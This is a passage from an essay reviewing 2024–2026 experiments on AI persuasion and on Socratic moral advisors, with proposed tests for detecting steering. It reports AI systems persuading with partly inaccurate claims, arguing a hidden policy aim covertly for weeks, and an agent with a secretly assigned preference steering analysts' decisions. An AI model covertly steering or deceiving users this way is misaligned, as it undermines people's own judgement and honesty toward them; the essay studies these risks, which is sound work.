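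The researchers gave the models one of eight strategies at random. The simplest was "Be as persuasive as you can", which moved opinion by 8.3 points. The most effective was to concentrate on facts and evidence, which moved it by 10.6 points. Two strategies that psychologists had thought promising did worse than the simplest one: moral reframing, which presents a position in terms of the listener's own moral values, and deep canvassing, in which campaigners ask people open questions, listen without judging them, and exchange personal stories.

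Deep canvassing is the strategy named here that most resembles a Socratic conversation, so its poor result suggests that questions and sympathetic listening do little to make a model more persuasive. However, doing worse than the simplest prompt does not mean it had no effect. Deep canvassing may also depend on the canvasser having personal experiences to share, which a language model lacks.

Hackenburg and colleagues found that models were more persuasive when they made more checkable factual claims. Across the strategies they compared, each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more opinion change. The correlation was 0.76, but it is very uncertain, with a plausible range of 0.05 to 0.99. The evidence is stronger across all the models, prompts and training methods, where the number of claims explained 44 percent of the variation in persuasiveness.

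If facts account for most of the persuasion, an assistant that only asks questions should be fairly unpersuasive. This fits the trial of Chip and the conspiracy experiment in which a model without evidence changed beliefs much less. But Lara and Deckers also want their assistant to supply facts, which is its first job.

#### Accuracy, training and personal details

The researchers checked 466,769 of the models' claims, mostly with another language model whose ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers. About 81 percent of the claims were accurate. The most persuasive methods tended to produce less accurate claims. For example, when one version of GPT-4o was told to concentrate on facts, 62 percent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 percent under other strategies.

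The falsehoods don't seem to have caused the extra persuasion. When the researchers told a model to make information up, its claims became slightly less accurate but no more persuasive. More likely, models make more mistakes as they fit more claims into a conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that the most persuasive combination of methods would move opinion by 15.9 points, with the model making 22 checkable claims per conversation, about 30 percent of them inaccurate.

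Training also made chatbots more persuasive. The researchers used 56,283 conversations to train a model that predicts how much each possible reply will change someone's opinion. A chatbot then drafted at least 12 replies at every turn and sent the one with the largest predicted effect. This raised the effect of a small, freely available model from about 6 points to 9, roughly the same as that of a version of GPT-4o, a far larger model.

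Lara would let SocrAI discover its own conversational tactics, and this experiment shows why the definition of success matters. If designers rewarded the assistant whenever users revised their first opinion, it could learn to ask whichever questions make people give in, even if nobody had chosen a conclusion for it. Rewarding better arguments would be safer, but the quality of an argument is much harder to measure than a change in a rating.

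Personal information made little difference. In some conversations, the model received the participant's initial rating and written reasons. In others, the researchers also used details such as age and political party to train it. Using personal information added 0.4 points on average, and no method added more than one point.

*Personalized to Persuade* (2026) reviews the conflicting results and suggests that studies may disagree because they use personal information in different ways. The conflict with Salvi and colleagues may also be smaller than it looks. They compared each version of GPT-4 with human debaters, and only one comparison was statistically significant, which doesn't establish that the two versions differed. A chatbot that responds to what someone has just written is already tailoring its arguments to her, even if it has no other information about her.

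When the researchers contacted participants from the first experiment a month later, 36 to 42 percent of the original change remained.

### Champion debaters and canvassers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared the persuasiveness of AI with that of people who had strong reasons to do well. The paper, first released in June 2026, reports four experiments covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people.

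The human persuaders included 56 debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, spent about eight hours on paid research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 such conversations. Participants weren't told whether they were talking to a person or an AI. The table shows how far each group moved opinion on a 100-point scale, compared with a nonpolitical chat.

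| Persuaders | Average effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coached debaters spent eight hours with a tool that let them talk to the AI that had beaten them, reread their own conversations, and see what the AI would have said at any point in them. Their messages became longer and contained more facts, but their results improved so little that the change could have been due to chance. Among people who initially opposed the position, 48 percent supported it after talking with the AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking with humans, depending on the group.

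The AI won mainly because it wrote more. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared in under a second, whereas debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers made the AI write as briefly and slowly as a debater, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

A Socratic assistant that asks one short question at a time would lose much of this advantage. It still wouldn't be harmless, because the slow, brief AI was as persuasive as coached world-class debaters. That AI had a side to argue and could choose its dozen claims.

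In 71 percent of the human conversations, persuaders reported relying more on stories, the other person's values, or open questions and listening than on facts. Hackenburg and colleagues found that these conversations were no more persuasive than the ones that relied on facts. The persuaders chose their own approach, so the comparison may partly reflect differences between the persuaders who chose each one. Still, the finding agrees with the result for deep canvassing, and neither suggests that asking questions is especially effective at changing political opinions.

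People were bad at recognizing false claims. The share of inaccurate claims in a conversation was almost unrelated to whether people thought their partner had lied or made things up, and people felt they had learned just as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. This distinction offers limited reassurance because 37 claims in 14 minutes are hard to inspect, and a persuader who sincerely gives reasons can still mislead people if some of the reasons are false.

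#### Money, and ten months later

In the last experiment, people could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking with Claude Opus 4.6 or with a canvasser from a firm that had spent seven years raising money for the charity. Compared with an unrelated chat, the canvassers raised the average donation by about 7 pence and the AI raised it by 21 pence. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) also reports sizable effects on political acts. However, Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier evidence that effects on opinions and on actions can be unrelated, and that conversations full of information are less effective at getting people to act. An assistant that hardly changed the nurse's opinion might therefore still affect whether she reports her colleague.

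In September 2026, the researchers contacted everyone again. Among people who answered, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months. The humans' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which the researchers couldn't distinguish from zero. The effect on donations had also disappeared.

This is a much larger loss than in the 2024 conspiracy experiments, where belief hadn't measurably recovered after two months. The later follow-up may explain some of the difference. People also keep hearing arguments about taxes and immigration, but few hear new arguments about the moon landing. A moral view that nobody around Marta ever challenges could be more like a belief about the moon landing.

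### Eight weeks of covert argument

Researchers paid people in these experiments to have a political conversation. Outside an experiment, those people might close the window or never raise the subject. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, found that seven recent models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements, with Claude models the most persuasive and Grok the least. But an advertisement reaches people who didn't ask for it, which a chatbot can't easily do. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that the impressive study results have not turned into real-world persuasion.

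Some people fear a slower kind of influence, in which a chatbot that someone uses every day for recipes and emails slips in favorable remarks about a policy whenever it can, and the remarks add up over months. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested this in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, a preregistered experiment that randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three groups.

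| Group | Chatbot for eight weeks | Afterward |
|---|---|---|
| Covert persuasion | Argued against the user's view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up | No extra conversation |
| Open persuasion | Unmodified | One openly persuasive conversation |
| Comparison | Unmodified | No extra conversation |

Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. On a question with only two answers, these are equivalent to about 1 and 21 percentage points. In other words, covert persuasion won over roughly one extra person in a hundred, and open persuasion 21. (The 21 isn't comparable with the 12.9 points above, which are an average movement on a scale.)

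The result is good evidence against the simplest version of the fear that chatbots endanger democracy. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably exaggerate the danger, because chatbots can't force anyone into an openly persuasive conversation. Changing one person in a hundred could still decide a very close referendum, but a campaign that could achieve only that in eight weeks might prefer to spend its money on other methods.

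This comparison doesn't show that hiding an aim weakens persuasion, because the two groups also differed in how much argument they were likely to encounter. An economic policy may come up only a few times in eight weeks of ordinary requests, while the open conversation was entirely about the policy. In the conspiracy experiments, which held the subject constant, telling people about the AI's aim barely changed the effect. The 21 points also probably come from ratings soon after the conversation, and if the change faded as it did in the 2026 follow-up, most of it would be gone within a year.

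The covert chatbot also had to argue against what people already thought, which is hard. A covert chatbot that strengthened existing opinions would meet less resistance, but this experiment didn't test one.

Marta opens the conversation with a moral advisor because she wants to talk about her father. Unlike the chatbots in this experiment, an advisor with a hidden aim wouldn't need to wait for the subject to come up, and it would have her full attention for as long as she wanted help.

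#### When people ask for help with the decision

An experiment with data analysts is closer to Marta's situation. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin asked 50 specialists in cause and effect to analyze data with an AI agent and recommend whether to roll out or discontinue a policy. The analysis involved four decisions, each with two defensible options. A coin flip determined which option the agent would favor for each decision, and the agent then made the best honest case for that option. The specialists didn't know that the agent had been assigned a preference.

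Participants chose the agent's option 86 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance. Afterward, more than half considered the recommendation more their own than the agent's. When explaining their choices, 77 percent repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes nearly word for word, but only 15 percent mentioned the agent.

The agent also had a randomly assigned preference about the final recommendation, which had a much smaller effect of about 17 percentage points that could have been due to chance. But its preferences on the four earlier decisions were enough to predict 82 percent of the final recommendations, compared with 61 percent for always guessing the more common one. Herdağdelen and colleagues hadn't planned this analysis, so it needs repeating. If it holds up, it is a problem for the rule that the user makes the final decision, because the specialists made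 that decision after the agent had influenced most of the steps that led to it.

The sample was small, at fifty people, and the choices were technical rather than moral. Either option was reasonable, so going along with the agent was not a mistake. But many moral problems also have more than one reasonable option, including which of two fair questions to consider first. The experiment by Velez and colleagues is therefore somewhat reassuring about chatbots that people use for other things, but much less so about advisors that people consult on a question where the advisor has a preference.

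### Discussions with no assigned side

Unlike the models in all of these experiments, those in *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) had no side to argue for. In this preregistered experiment, 4,088 Americans discussed policy proposals with one of six models: GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 4, Llama 4 Scout or DeepSeek V3.1. The 65 proposals covered 12 topics and included taxing the wealth of the richest people, ending most voting by mail, building new nuclear plants, and giving every adult $1,000 a month. Half of the topics concerned chatbots themselves, including how humanlike they should be.

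The models' only special instruction was not to reveal their name or the company that made them. Participants could edit a ready-made opening message, which asked the chatbot to be a "discussion partner" and help them explore their own views. A quarter of the participants talked about travel instead, as a control. The policy conversations lasted ten minutes on average.

About 44 percent of the people who discussed a policy said the conversation had changed their views. Individual ratings moved by an average of 0.94 points on a ten-point scale for political topics and 1.30 points for topics about chatbots. These averages count movement in either direction, and some of it would have happened without a conversation because people rarely give exactly the same answer twice. The net shifts were larger than in the control group but modest compared with those produced by models instructed to persuade.

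#### Deliberative polls as a standard

To judge whether these shifts were desirable, Hewitt and colleagues compared them with the results of deliberative polls. The political scientist James Fishkin developed these polls in the 1980s to find out what people would think if they had more time and information. Randomly chosen participants read balanced briefing materials, discuss the issues in small groups, and question experts who disagree with each other. They answer the same survey before and after.

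*Before You Poll with LLMs* (2026) describes one such poll, America in One Room, which brought together 526 registered voters in 2019. The voters received materials on immigration, healthcare, the economy, the environment and foreign policy. Hewitt and colleagues used proposals from this poll and three later ones.

This standard is attractive because people can apply it without agreeing on the right answer. Supporters and opponents of a wealth tax may both accept that reading about it and discussing it with each other are fair ways to change one's mind. If conversations with AI move people in the same directions as reading and discussion do, that is some reason to think the AI's influence is legitimate.

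Across the proposals, the directions tended to match. If there were no connection, an association at least this strong would appear in about 2 percent of experiments for the political topics and 1 percent for the topics about chatbots (*p* = 0.02 and 0.01). The association held in both parties and among people with different initial opinions.

These percentages indicate that the association is unlikely to be a fluke, but they don't measure how close it is. A loose match across many proposals can be just as statistically significant as a close match across a few. Random variation in both sets of results also makes the match look looser than it is. The experiment supports the claim that AI conversations and deliberation tend to shift opinions in the same direction, which is weaker than the claim that one could replace the other.

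Because the travel group showed no such association, Hewitt and colleagues conclude that the matching shifts came from discussing the policy with the AI, not just from thinking about it. Showing that would have required a reflection task, which the experiment didn't include. The travel group, which served as the control, was also only a third as large as the other group, so an association would have been harder to detect there.

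#### Better informed, or the same lean?

The hopeful explanation for the match is that people learned something. Many Americans have probably never thought about ranked-choice voting, in which voters list candidates in order of preference. A conversation with a model could cover how it works, just as the briefing materials did, and people who understood it better might come to similar conclusions. Participants in earlier deliberative polls did gain knowledge.

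The less hopeful explanation is that the models lean the same way as the people who wrote the briefing materials. Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge that experts have to choose what goes into these materials and can't do so from a "view from nowhere". Language models learn from a lot of writing by similar experts. If the materials and the models both presented the case for solar power more sympathetically than the case against it, people would move the same way after a poll and after a chat, whatever the truth about solar power.

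The similarity among the six models fits either explanation. Hewitt and colleagues found no overall differences in how the models changed people's views, although people rated GPT-5 as less accurate, compelling and enjoyable than the others in most respects. Perhaps all six gave roughly the same correct information. But Hewitt and colleagues cite evidence that the political biases of different models are highly correlated, so similar results from six models may be little stronger evidence than a result from one. Only about 40 people discussed each topic with each model, so the study could also have missed fairly large differences.

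A model with no assigned side can still move people in one direction, as Frantzi and colleagues found with feminism. Also, half of the topics the models discussed in the experiment with policy proposals were about how companies should design chatbots, a subject in which the models' developers have a financial interest.

Unlike deliberation in the original polls, the AI conversations showed no sign of reducing polarization. In the polls, opinions became less spread out, and the gap between Democrats and Republicans shrank by 0.31 points on the ten-point scale. After the AI conversations, opinions were slightly more spread out than before, though the increase wasn't significantly larger than in the control group and may mean little. The gap between the parties hadn't clearly changed. Socratic dialogue about guns and abortion did make extreme views more moderate, so the effect on polarization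 may depend on how the chatbot conducts the conversation.

Hewitt and colleagues suggest that sycophancy might be responsible. A chatbot may challenge a Republican's opinions less than a Democrat would. The result doesn't show whether people were better informed, since learning more about a policy can also sharpen disagreements.

A knowledge test would help separate the two explanations, but Hewitt and colleagues don't report one. If people had learned more from the conversations, they should have answered more factual questions correctly afterward, and those who learned most should generally have changed their views most. Even that result wouldn't be conclusive, because a one-sided selection of true facts would also raise scores. Researchers would need to include questions about facts that support each side.

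Another test would compare shifts in support only among proposals that the same party favors. Suppose the polls and the models both raised support for everything Democrats like and lowered it for everything Republicans like. Their shifts would match across all the proposals, and a shared lean alone could explain that. But if the polls and the models both moved people strongly toward one Democratic proposal and away from another, a general lean to the left couldn't explain it. Deliberative polls with briefing materials from several rival groups would be better still, though expensive.

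Both explanations are probably partly right. It seems most likely that learning matters for technical proposals, such as a change in a tax credit, and that the models' shared lean matters for proposals that depend more on values, such as how much the rich owe everyone else. The experiment makes it less likely that a popular model was quietly shifting its users' views in a direction of its own, but it can't rule out that all the models were shifting views in the same direction.

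### Warnings and developers' rules

If people can't see an AI's political lean, telling them about it might help. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 Americans talk with ChatGPT about an economic misconception they held. ChatGPT was 28 percent less persuasive when participants first read a short message saying that it was biased against their party. In the transcripts, the warned participants pushed back more and were less receptive. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) also reports that a little preparation makes people harder to persuade.

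However, ChatGPT was correcting misconceptions in DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment, so the people who resisted it because of a warning kept more of their mistaken beliefs. A politician could produce the same effect by calling every chatbot biased, without any evidence.

Warnings also failed in an experiment by Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues (2026), in which people wrote about political issues with an AI that suggested text favoring one side. The writers' opinions shifted toward that side even when they were warned about the bias. One possible reason is that people resist a chatbot's arguments in a debate more than suggested phrases they have accepted into their own essays. A Socratic assistant may be more like the writing assistant, because the user states the conclusions herself. If so, a label warning of bias would protect Marta less than it would someone debating a chatbot.

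OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company wants its models to behave, has listed human agency among its five main values since October 2026. Under Anthropic's constitution, its Claude models should be even-handed on political questions, generally keep their opinions on divisive issues to themselves, and respect people's right to reach their own conclusions.

A model could follow such rules and still change people's opinions, as the models without an assigned side did. This may be fine, because someone who learns how a tax works may have a good reason to change her mind about it. But a rule against stating opinions doesn't determine which facts about the tax a model should mention first, or which question it should ask next.

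## How to tell whether an advisor's questions steer

Readers have long worried that Socrates asks leading questions. In a geometry lesson in Plato's *Meno*, written in about 385 BC, he insists that he is only asking questions, although he seems to give the answer away. The lesson is a useful comparison for moral advisors because it is fairly easy to see why his leading questions are harmless.

### The geometry lesson

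Meno, a young visitor to Athens, doubts that people can search for something they don't already know. Socrates replies that learning is remembering. To demonstrate this, he calls over an enslaved boy from Meno's household who has never studied geometry. In MIT OpenCourseWare's annotated translation of the *Meno*, Socrates tells Meno to watch whether the boy is remembering or learning from him.

Socrates draws a square with sides of two feet, and the boy works out that its area is four square feet. Socrates asks how long the sides of a square with twice that area would be, and the boy says twice as long. Socrates extends the sides to four feet, and the boy sees that the new square contains four of the old ones, so its area is 16 square feet, not eight. The right length must be between two and four feet, so he guesses three, but three times three is nine. He then admits that he doesn't know.

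Socrates starts again with four copies of the original square, arranged to make one large square. He draws a diagonal across each copy, and the four diagonals enclose a tilted square in the middle. Each diagonal cuts a copy in half. The tilted square contains four of these halves and the original square contains two, so the tilted square has twice the area, or eight square feet. Its side is the diagonal of the original square, which is √8 feet long, or about 2.83 feet. No whole number or fraction can express this length exactly, but Socrates had told the boy that he could point to the line instead of counting.

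Socrates invites Meno to catch him teaching the boy, and many readers think he does teach him. Socrates draws the diagonal himself, then asks the boy whether it cuts each square in two. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Plato*, Socrates clearly asks leading questions and even shows the boy the answer in the form of a question. On this reading, it matters more that the boy works through the reasoning and sees that the answer follows from things he already believed.

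Vlastos (1965) makes a similar point in *Anamnesis in the Meno* about the boy's two mistakes. Correcting them means proving that they conflict with the rule that a square's area is its side multiplied by itself. The argument does not depend on the look of the figure, which may have been only a rough sketch. A dishonest Socrates could have hinted that the answer was three feet, but the boy would still have counted nine squares. It matters little who suggested the diagonal, because anyone can check it.

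A person can follow each step of an argument without understanding the result. In *From ancient Greece to modern education*, Goldin, Pezzatti and colleagues (2011) put Socrates' 50 questions to modern adults and teenagers. Most made the same mistakes as the boy, and after following the whole argument, almost half couldn't double a square of a different size. This might not have surprised Socrates, who says the boy's new opinions are like a dream and would become knowledge only if someone asked him the same questions "many times and in many ways".

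### Whether moral questions allow the same check

Earlier in the dialogue, Socrates questions Meno himself about virtue. Meno defines it as desiring fine things and being able to get them. Socrates asks whether desiring fine things means desiring good things, and Meno says that it does. Socrates then argues that everyone wants good things, because nobody wants to be harmed and miserable. In the notes to the MIT OpenCourseWare edition, the translator calls this a kind of trick. The Greek word for "bad" covers both what is wicked and what is bad for the person who has it, so Meno could have replied that a thief wants something wicked that will make him rich.

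A moment later, Socrates asks whether Meno wasn't just saying that virtue is wanting good things. "I did say that," Meno answers, but his words had been "desiring" and "fine". The boy could have caught a mistake like this by counting squares, but Meno had no equally simple check.

People can check some parts of a moral conversation. Marta can look up how often people fall a third time, and the nurse can see for herself that two of her principles conflict. But Vlastos points out that when Socrates looks for a definition, his arguments can show that an answer is wrong and can't prove that another is right. Moral advisors have the same limitation. They can rule out some views that contradict themselves or rest on false claims, but several views usually remain.

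The covert ethics coach in Hong Kong could have used fair questions to push people in opposite directions. But no series of questions about the square would convince one careful boy that the side is three feet and another that it is the diagonal. Moral issues probably vary in whether fair questions can lead people to opposite answers. It would be hard to find fair questions that lead people to approve of torturing animals for fun, but easy to find some that lead the nurse either to report her colleague or to protect him.

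### Koralus on nudging and inquiry

In *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents*, Koralus (2025), a philosopher at Oxford, tries to explain how someone else's question can change a person's view while the view remains her own. Koralus thinks people will need AI to cope with increasingly complicated choices. Without it they may lose the ability to act effectively, but if it frames every choice for them, they may stop governing themselves.

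He contrasts nudging with philosophical inquiry. In his example of a nudge, a hungry man in a hurry opens a food delivery app. He usually orders fish and vegetables from a good restaurant nearby, and he would choose the same if he thought about it for an hour. But the app displays a large sign that reads, "Have you seen what's most popular today in your area?" He worries about missing out and orders what's popular instead. The sign gives him accurate information and removes none of his options, but it makes him act on a reason he would reject on reflection.

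His example of inquiry starts with someone who accepts the theory that knowledge is justified true belief. They consider a person who looks at a watch at noon and believes that it is noon, but the watch shows noon only because it is broken. Most people conclude that this person doesn't know the time, although the belief is true and seems justified, so they give up the theory. They change their minds by their own standards, whether a teacher asked the question or they thought of it themselves.

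Asking questions isn't enough to make an influence legitimate, since the app's sign was a question. It isn't necessary either, because noticing something that doesn't fit one's theory can have the same effect as a philosopher's question. Koralus thinks legitimacy depends on whether the influence helps a person toward what he calls erotetic equilibrium, from the Greek word for a question.

A judgement is in erotetic equilibrium if the person would keep it whichever of an appropriate range of questions she considered. Whether a judgement is in equilibrium therefore depends on which questions are in the range. For example, Marta might still think her father should stay at home after considering any question about his wishes, but change her mind after considering a question about his falls. Her judgement would then be in equilibrium relative to the questions about his wishes, but not relative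 to a set that included the question about his falls.

If a person had to ask herself all these questions, she would never be able to decide anything. Koralus requires only that she respond to a question when it comes up. He compares this with choosing dinner from the fridge. If she has stocked it carefully, she can take whatever appeals to her and will probably stand by the choice later, but she probably won't if it contains mostly cake and champagne.

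#### Why the advisor needs views of its own

A sophist can look just like a philosopher, so Koralus also requires the advisor to aim at helping the user reach equilibrium. The advisor can't do that without looking for the truth too, because it would otherwise have no basis for deciding which questions to raise. Lara and Deckers, by contrast, want an assistant with no moral outlook.

He models his advisor on a good philosophy tutor. The tutor's opinions influence which questions the student has to face, because the tutor raises the questions they think their own view answers best. But the student may answer them differently, and a beginner may not even be able to tell what the tutor thinks. If they still disagree at the end, both may be in equilibrium.

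An advisor whose own views guide its questions seems more realistic than a neutral one, because somebody has to choose the questions and an informed choice is better than a random one. However, this makes steering harder to detect, because an honest tutor and a subtle propagandist both choose questions that favor their own views. Unlike the propagandist, the tutor would be content for the student to reach another conclusion, but a transcript may not show this.

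Koralus ends by listing design features for an advisor. It should help people reach equilibrium with as little mental effort as possible. It should work from each user's "inquiry complexes", the structured sets of questions that the user's communities think a judgement should withstand. Conversations should be private enough to protect freedom of thought, so that people don't censor themselves while they are still making up their minds. Users should own and control their advisors, which should be secure against tampering. Advisors should learn from users and from each other, with permission, and compete in an open market. A modular design would let people add improvements without giving up control.

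Most of these features would make it harder for a company or government to take over someone's advisor, which would help against a secret target like the one in Hong Kong. They would do less about an advisor that is entirely loyal to its user but still asks a lopsided set of questions.

Koralus cites the 2024 conspiracy experiments as an early sign that a Socratic AI advisor isn't too ambitious a goal. The experiments are weak support for this, because nobody tested whether people would keep their new views after considering the questions that the model had left out.

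### Who decides which questions count

In this theory, whether a judgement is in equilibrium depends on which range of questions counts as "appropriate". Almost any judgement would be in equilibrium if the range were small enough, and hardly any would be if it were unlimited, because someone could always ask whether an evil demon is deceiving us.

Koralus gives examples of questions that people can ignore. Scientists don't have to rule out the demon before they run an experiment, and someone enjoying dinner with friends needn't ask whether another table has lovelier friends. He accepts that nobody can fully settle which questions can be ignored, since that inquiry would need limits of its own. In practice, he relies on communities of truth-seekers. Philosophers who disagree about almost everything often agree on whether a piece of work is good, because they agree on which issues it should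 address.

That works fairly well within a profession, but moral problems often involve several communities. A nursing association would want the nurse to consider the next patient and the duty to report. Her colleagues on the ward might think she should first ask why he skipped the check and whether the shift was short of staff. Both lists could come from long experience. An advisor could combine them, but it is also supposed to save her effort, so it would have to leave something out.

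Koralus would let her choose which communities' questions to use. This protects her from an outsider's agenda, but she might choose a community that never asks the questions she would rather avoid. Believers in a conspiracy theory often have a reply ready for every question they consider reasonable, so their belief could be in equilibrium relative to those questions. Competition between advisors might not help much, because many people in the experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues preferred the sycophantic chatbot.

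Chatbots also differ from tutors in scale. A philosophy student usually has several tutors with different blind spots, so if one never asks about animals, another probably will. But millions of people may use the same language model, and if it regularly leaves out a question, they could all end up confident in judgements that the question would have changed. Koralus has a similar worry about personalized nudges. When everyone receives a different one, people have no shared experience to discuss, so they can't easily hold anyone responsible. Marta and her brother would have trouble noticing a pattern in their advisor's questions for the same reason.

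### Socratic nudges

Lara and a co-author considered whether SocrAI could nudge people without manipulating them. They think an influence is manipulative if it imposes aims foreign to the person, if she can't tell what it is doing, or if she can't easily resist it.

Many of the proposed "Socratic nudges" are reminders and signals. SocrAI could point out that a source is reliable, or that the user is contradicting something she said last week. A colored traffic light could show whether she is rested enough to think clearly. If she kept putting off something she had decided to do, SocrAI could remind her of her decision. Some of these nudges exploit a common human weakness, the wish to look consistent, but do so to make people think.

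They reject framing questions to nudge users toward doubt, even though SocrAI is supposed to encourage doubt. Users would notice the framing only after the argument had moved on, if they noticed at all. By this standard, Chip would probably count as manipulative, since participants didn't know that its instructions favored doubt.

The standard is sensible but incomplete. Lara and his co-author consider the condition about foreign aims met from the start because they take SocrAI to be neutral. A nudge could also meet the other two conditions and still steer, because the user may see the point of each nudge without seeing how the assistant chose it over others. The assistant's question about the car keys met both conditions, since Marta could see its point and was free to disagree.

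A more worrying proposal is to nudge users to see the decisions they reach with SocrAI as their own, because this would motivate them to act. On Koralus's account, a decision is a person's own because of how she reached it, so a nudge that only makes it feel like hers could hide from her that SocrAI steered it.

### Tests for steering: an analysis

The tests in this section are analysis rather than experimental findings. They combine elements of the experiments on persuasion and questioning, and nobody seems to have run all of them on a moral advisor.

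Researchers could have people on both sides of an issue talk with the advisor, then measure how their views change. If the advisor flatters its users, the two sides should move apart. If it always argues for the other side, they should move toward each other and might even switch sides. An advisor that steers users toward a fixed position would move both groups toward it, but so would a good argument that neither group had heard before.

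The next test would vary the questions and keep the issue the same. People who disagree about the nurse could write several sets of questions that they all accept as fair, and researchers could assign participants to the sets at random. If participants' final judgements depend on which set they received, the choice of questions steers them. Unlike a user, the researchers would know which questions each group was not asked.

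Both tests need a reflection task and a group that just answers twice, for comparison. Chip's trial had the first but not the second.

Koralus's theory suggests that researchers could also show people the questions the advisor left out, once the conversation is over. People who keep their judgement after seeing these questions are closer to equilibrium than people who change their minds again. Researchers should also score people's reasoning separately from their conclusions, preferably on a new case. In the geometry experiment, the new case was a square of a different size, and almost half of the participants failed on it.

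#### Why convergence isn't enough

Suppose people rate from 0 to 10 how sure they are that the nurse should report her colleague, and the average in the population is 5. Researchers pick one group who answered 3 and another who answered 7. After talking with an advisor, the groups average 4.5 and 5.5, so the gap between them has shrunk from 4 points to 1.

Regression to the mean could explain all of this. If *r* is the correlation between people's first and second answers when nothing happens in between, the usual prediction is:

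expected second rating = average + *r* × (first rating − average)

With *r* = 0.25, this gives 5 + 0.25 × (3 − 5) = 4.5 for the low group and 5 + 0.25 × (7 − 5) = 5.5 for the high group, even though the advisor would have had no effect.

Insight could produce the same averages. Perhaps people's answers are perfectly steady, but the low group hadn't thought about future patients and the high group hadn't thought about why the colleague skipped the check. Each group learns something and moves 1.5 points. Steering could also produce the same averages, if the operator told the advisor to bring everyone to 5.

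More groups would help to separate the explanations. The results in this table are made up.

| What people did | Started at 3 | Started at 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Answered twice, with no task | 3.5 | 6.5 |
| Wrote down their own reasons and doubts | 4.0 | 6.0 |
| Talked with the advisor (everyone) | 4.5 | 5.5 |
| Talked with the advisor, questions about patients | 5.5 | 6.5 |
| Talked with the advisor, questions about loyalty | 3.5 | 4.5 |

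The ratings drift half a point toward the middle on their own, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.75. Writing adds another half point, and so does the advisor. A researcher who looked only at the first three rows might conclude that the advisor makes people slightly more moderate.

Half of the people in each group received questions about patients and half received questions about loyalty. The last two rows show that the two halves' final ratings differ by two points, four times the advisor's apparent effect compared with writing. The two sets of questions push ratings in opposite directions, so most of their influence cancels out in the average.

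A difference between the two groups' judgements still doesn't prove that either set of questions is misleading. Each set may have raised something important that the other left out. To find out, the researchers could give everyone the set they had missed. If the two groups then reached about the same judgement, the difference came from incomplete questioning, and a longer conversation would fix it. If their judgements still differed, the questions people heard first had a lasting influence.

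Even if every set of questions led to the same result, people couldn't be sure the advisor wasn't steering them, because all the sets might leave out the same consideration. Detecting the smaller effects also requires large samples. If ratings within a group have a standard deviation of 2, the half-point difference between writing and talking is a *d* of 0.25. Detecting it four times out of five would take two groups of about 250 people each, and two more groups of that size for the other starting point.

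### Measuring how well people reason

Scoring reasoning separately from conclusions requires a measure of good moral reasoning. The best-known measures come from the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg, who divided moral development into six stages. In his account, children begin by avoiding punishment and pursuing their own interests. They later learn to meet other people's expectations and follow society's rules, and a few people eventually reason from abstract principles such as human rights. Kohlberg asked people about dilemmas, such as whether a man named Heinz should steal a drug if that is the only way to save his dying wife. He classified the reasons they gave, whichever answer they chose.

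In the 1970s James Rest turned this approach into a questionnaire, the Defining Issues Test. People read a dilemma, rate twelve considerations, and pick the four that matter most. The main score is the share of importance they give to considerations from the highest stages. Some of the considerations sound impressive but mean nothing, which helps identify people who choose based on how lofty the wording is.

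The test doesn't reward any particular decision, but it scores reasons by Kohlberg's stages, and ranking kinds of reasons is itself a moral claim. The nurse's loyalty to a friend would probably rank below respect for hospital rules, and both would rank below a universal principle about patients' rights. An advisor might raise nurses' scores by teaching them to care less about loyalty, so higher scores wouldn't show that it had improved their reasoning without steering them. Carol Gilligan objected that Kohlberg's scheme undervalues care for particular people compared with abstract justice.

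Critics have also argued that the test measures political views. In the early 1980s, psychologists had students retake it as they thought a left-wing radical would, and conservative students' scores went up. Apparently these students already understood the higher-stage reasons but didn't consider them the most important. Defenders reply that the scores contain information that politics and verbal ability don't explain. Both sides may be right, but a test with any political lean is a poor tool for detecting political steering.

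A narrower measure might be fairer. Researchers could ask the nurse for the best argument against her own decision and have people who accept that argument judge whether she understood it. This wouldn't measure every part of good reasoning, but it wouldn't favor either loyalty or patients' rights.

### Whether language models can judge moral arguments

Human judges are slow and expensive, so researchers will want to use language models to score the reasoning. An AI advisor also has to judge arguments to choose its next question. Two papers from 2026 give reasons for caution about relying on language models to judge arguments.

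Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, collected more than 600 answers to six dilemmas from 13 models and had other models assign each answer to one of Kohlberg's stages. The judging models put 86 percent of the answers in the two highest stages, compared with roughly 20 percent for human adults. Model size and prompt wording made little difference. Kasat and colleagues call this "moral ventriloquism", meaning that training has given the models the language of mature moral reasoning without the development that normally comes with it.

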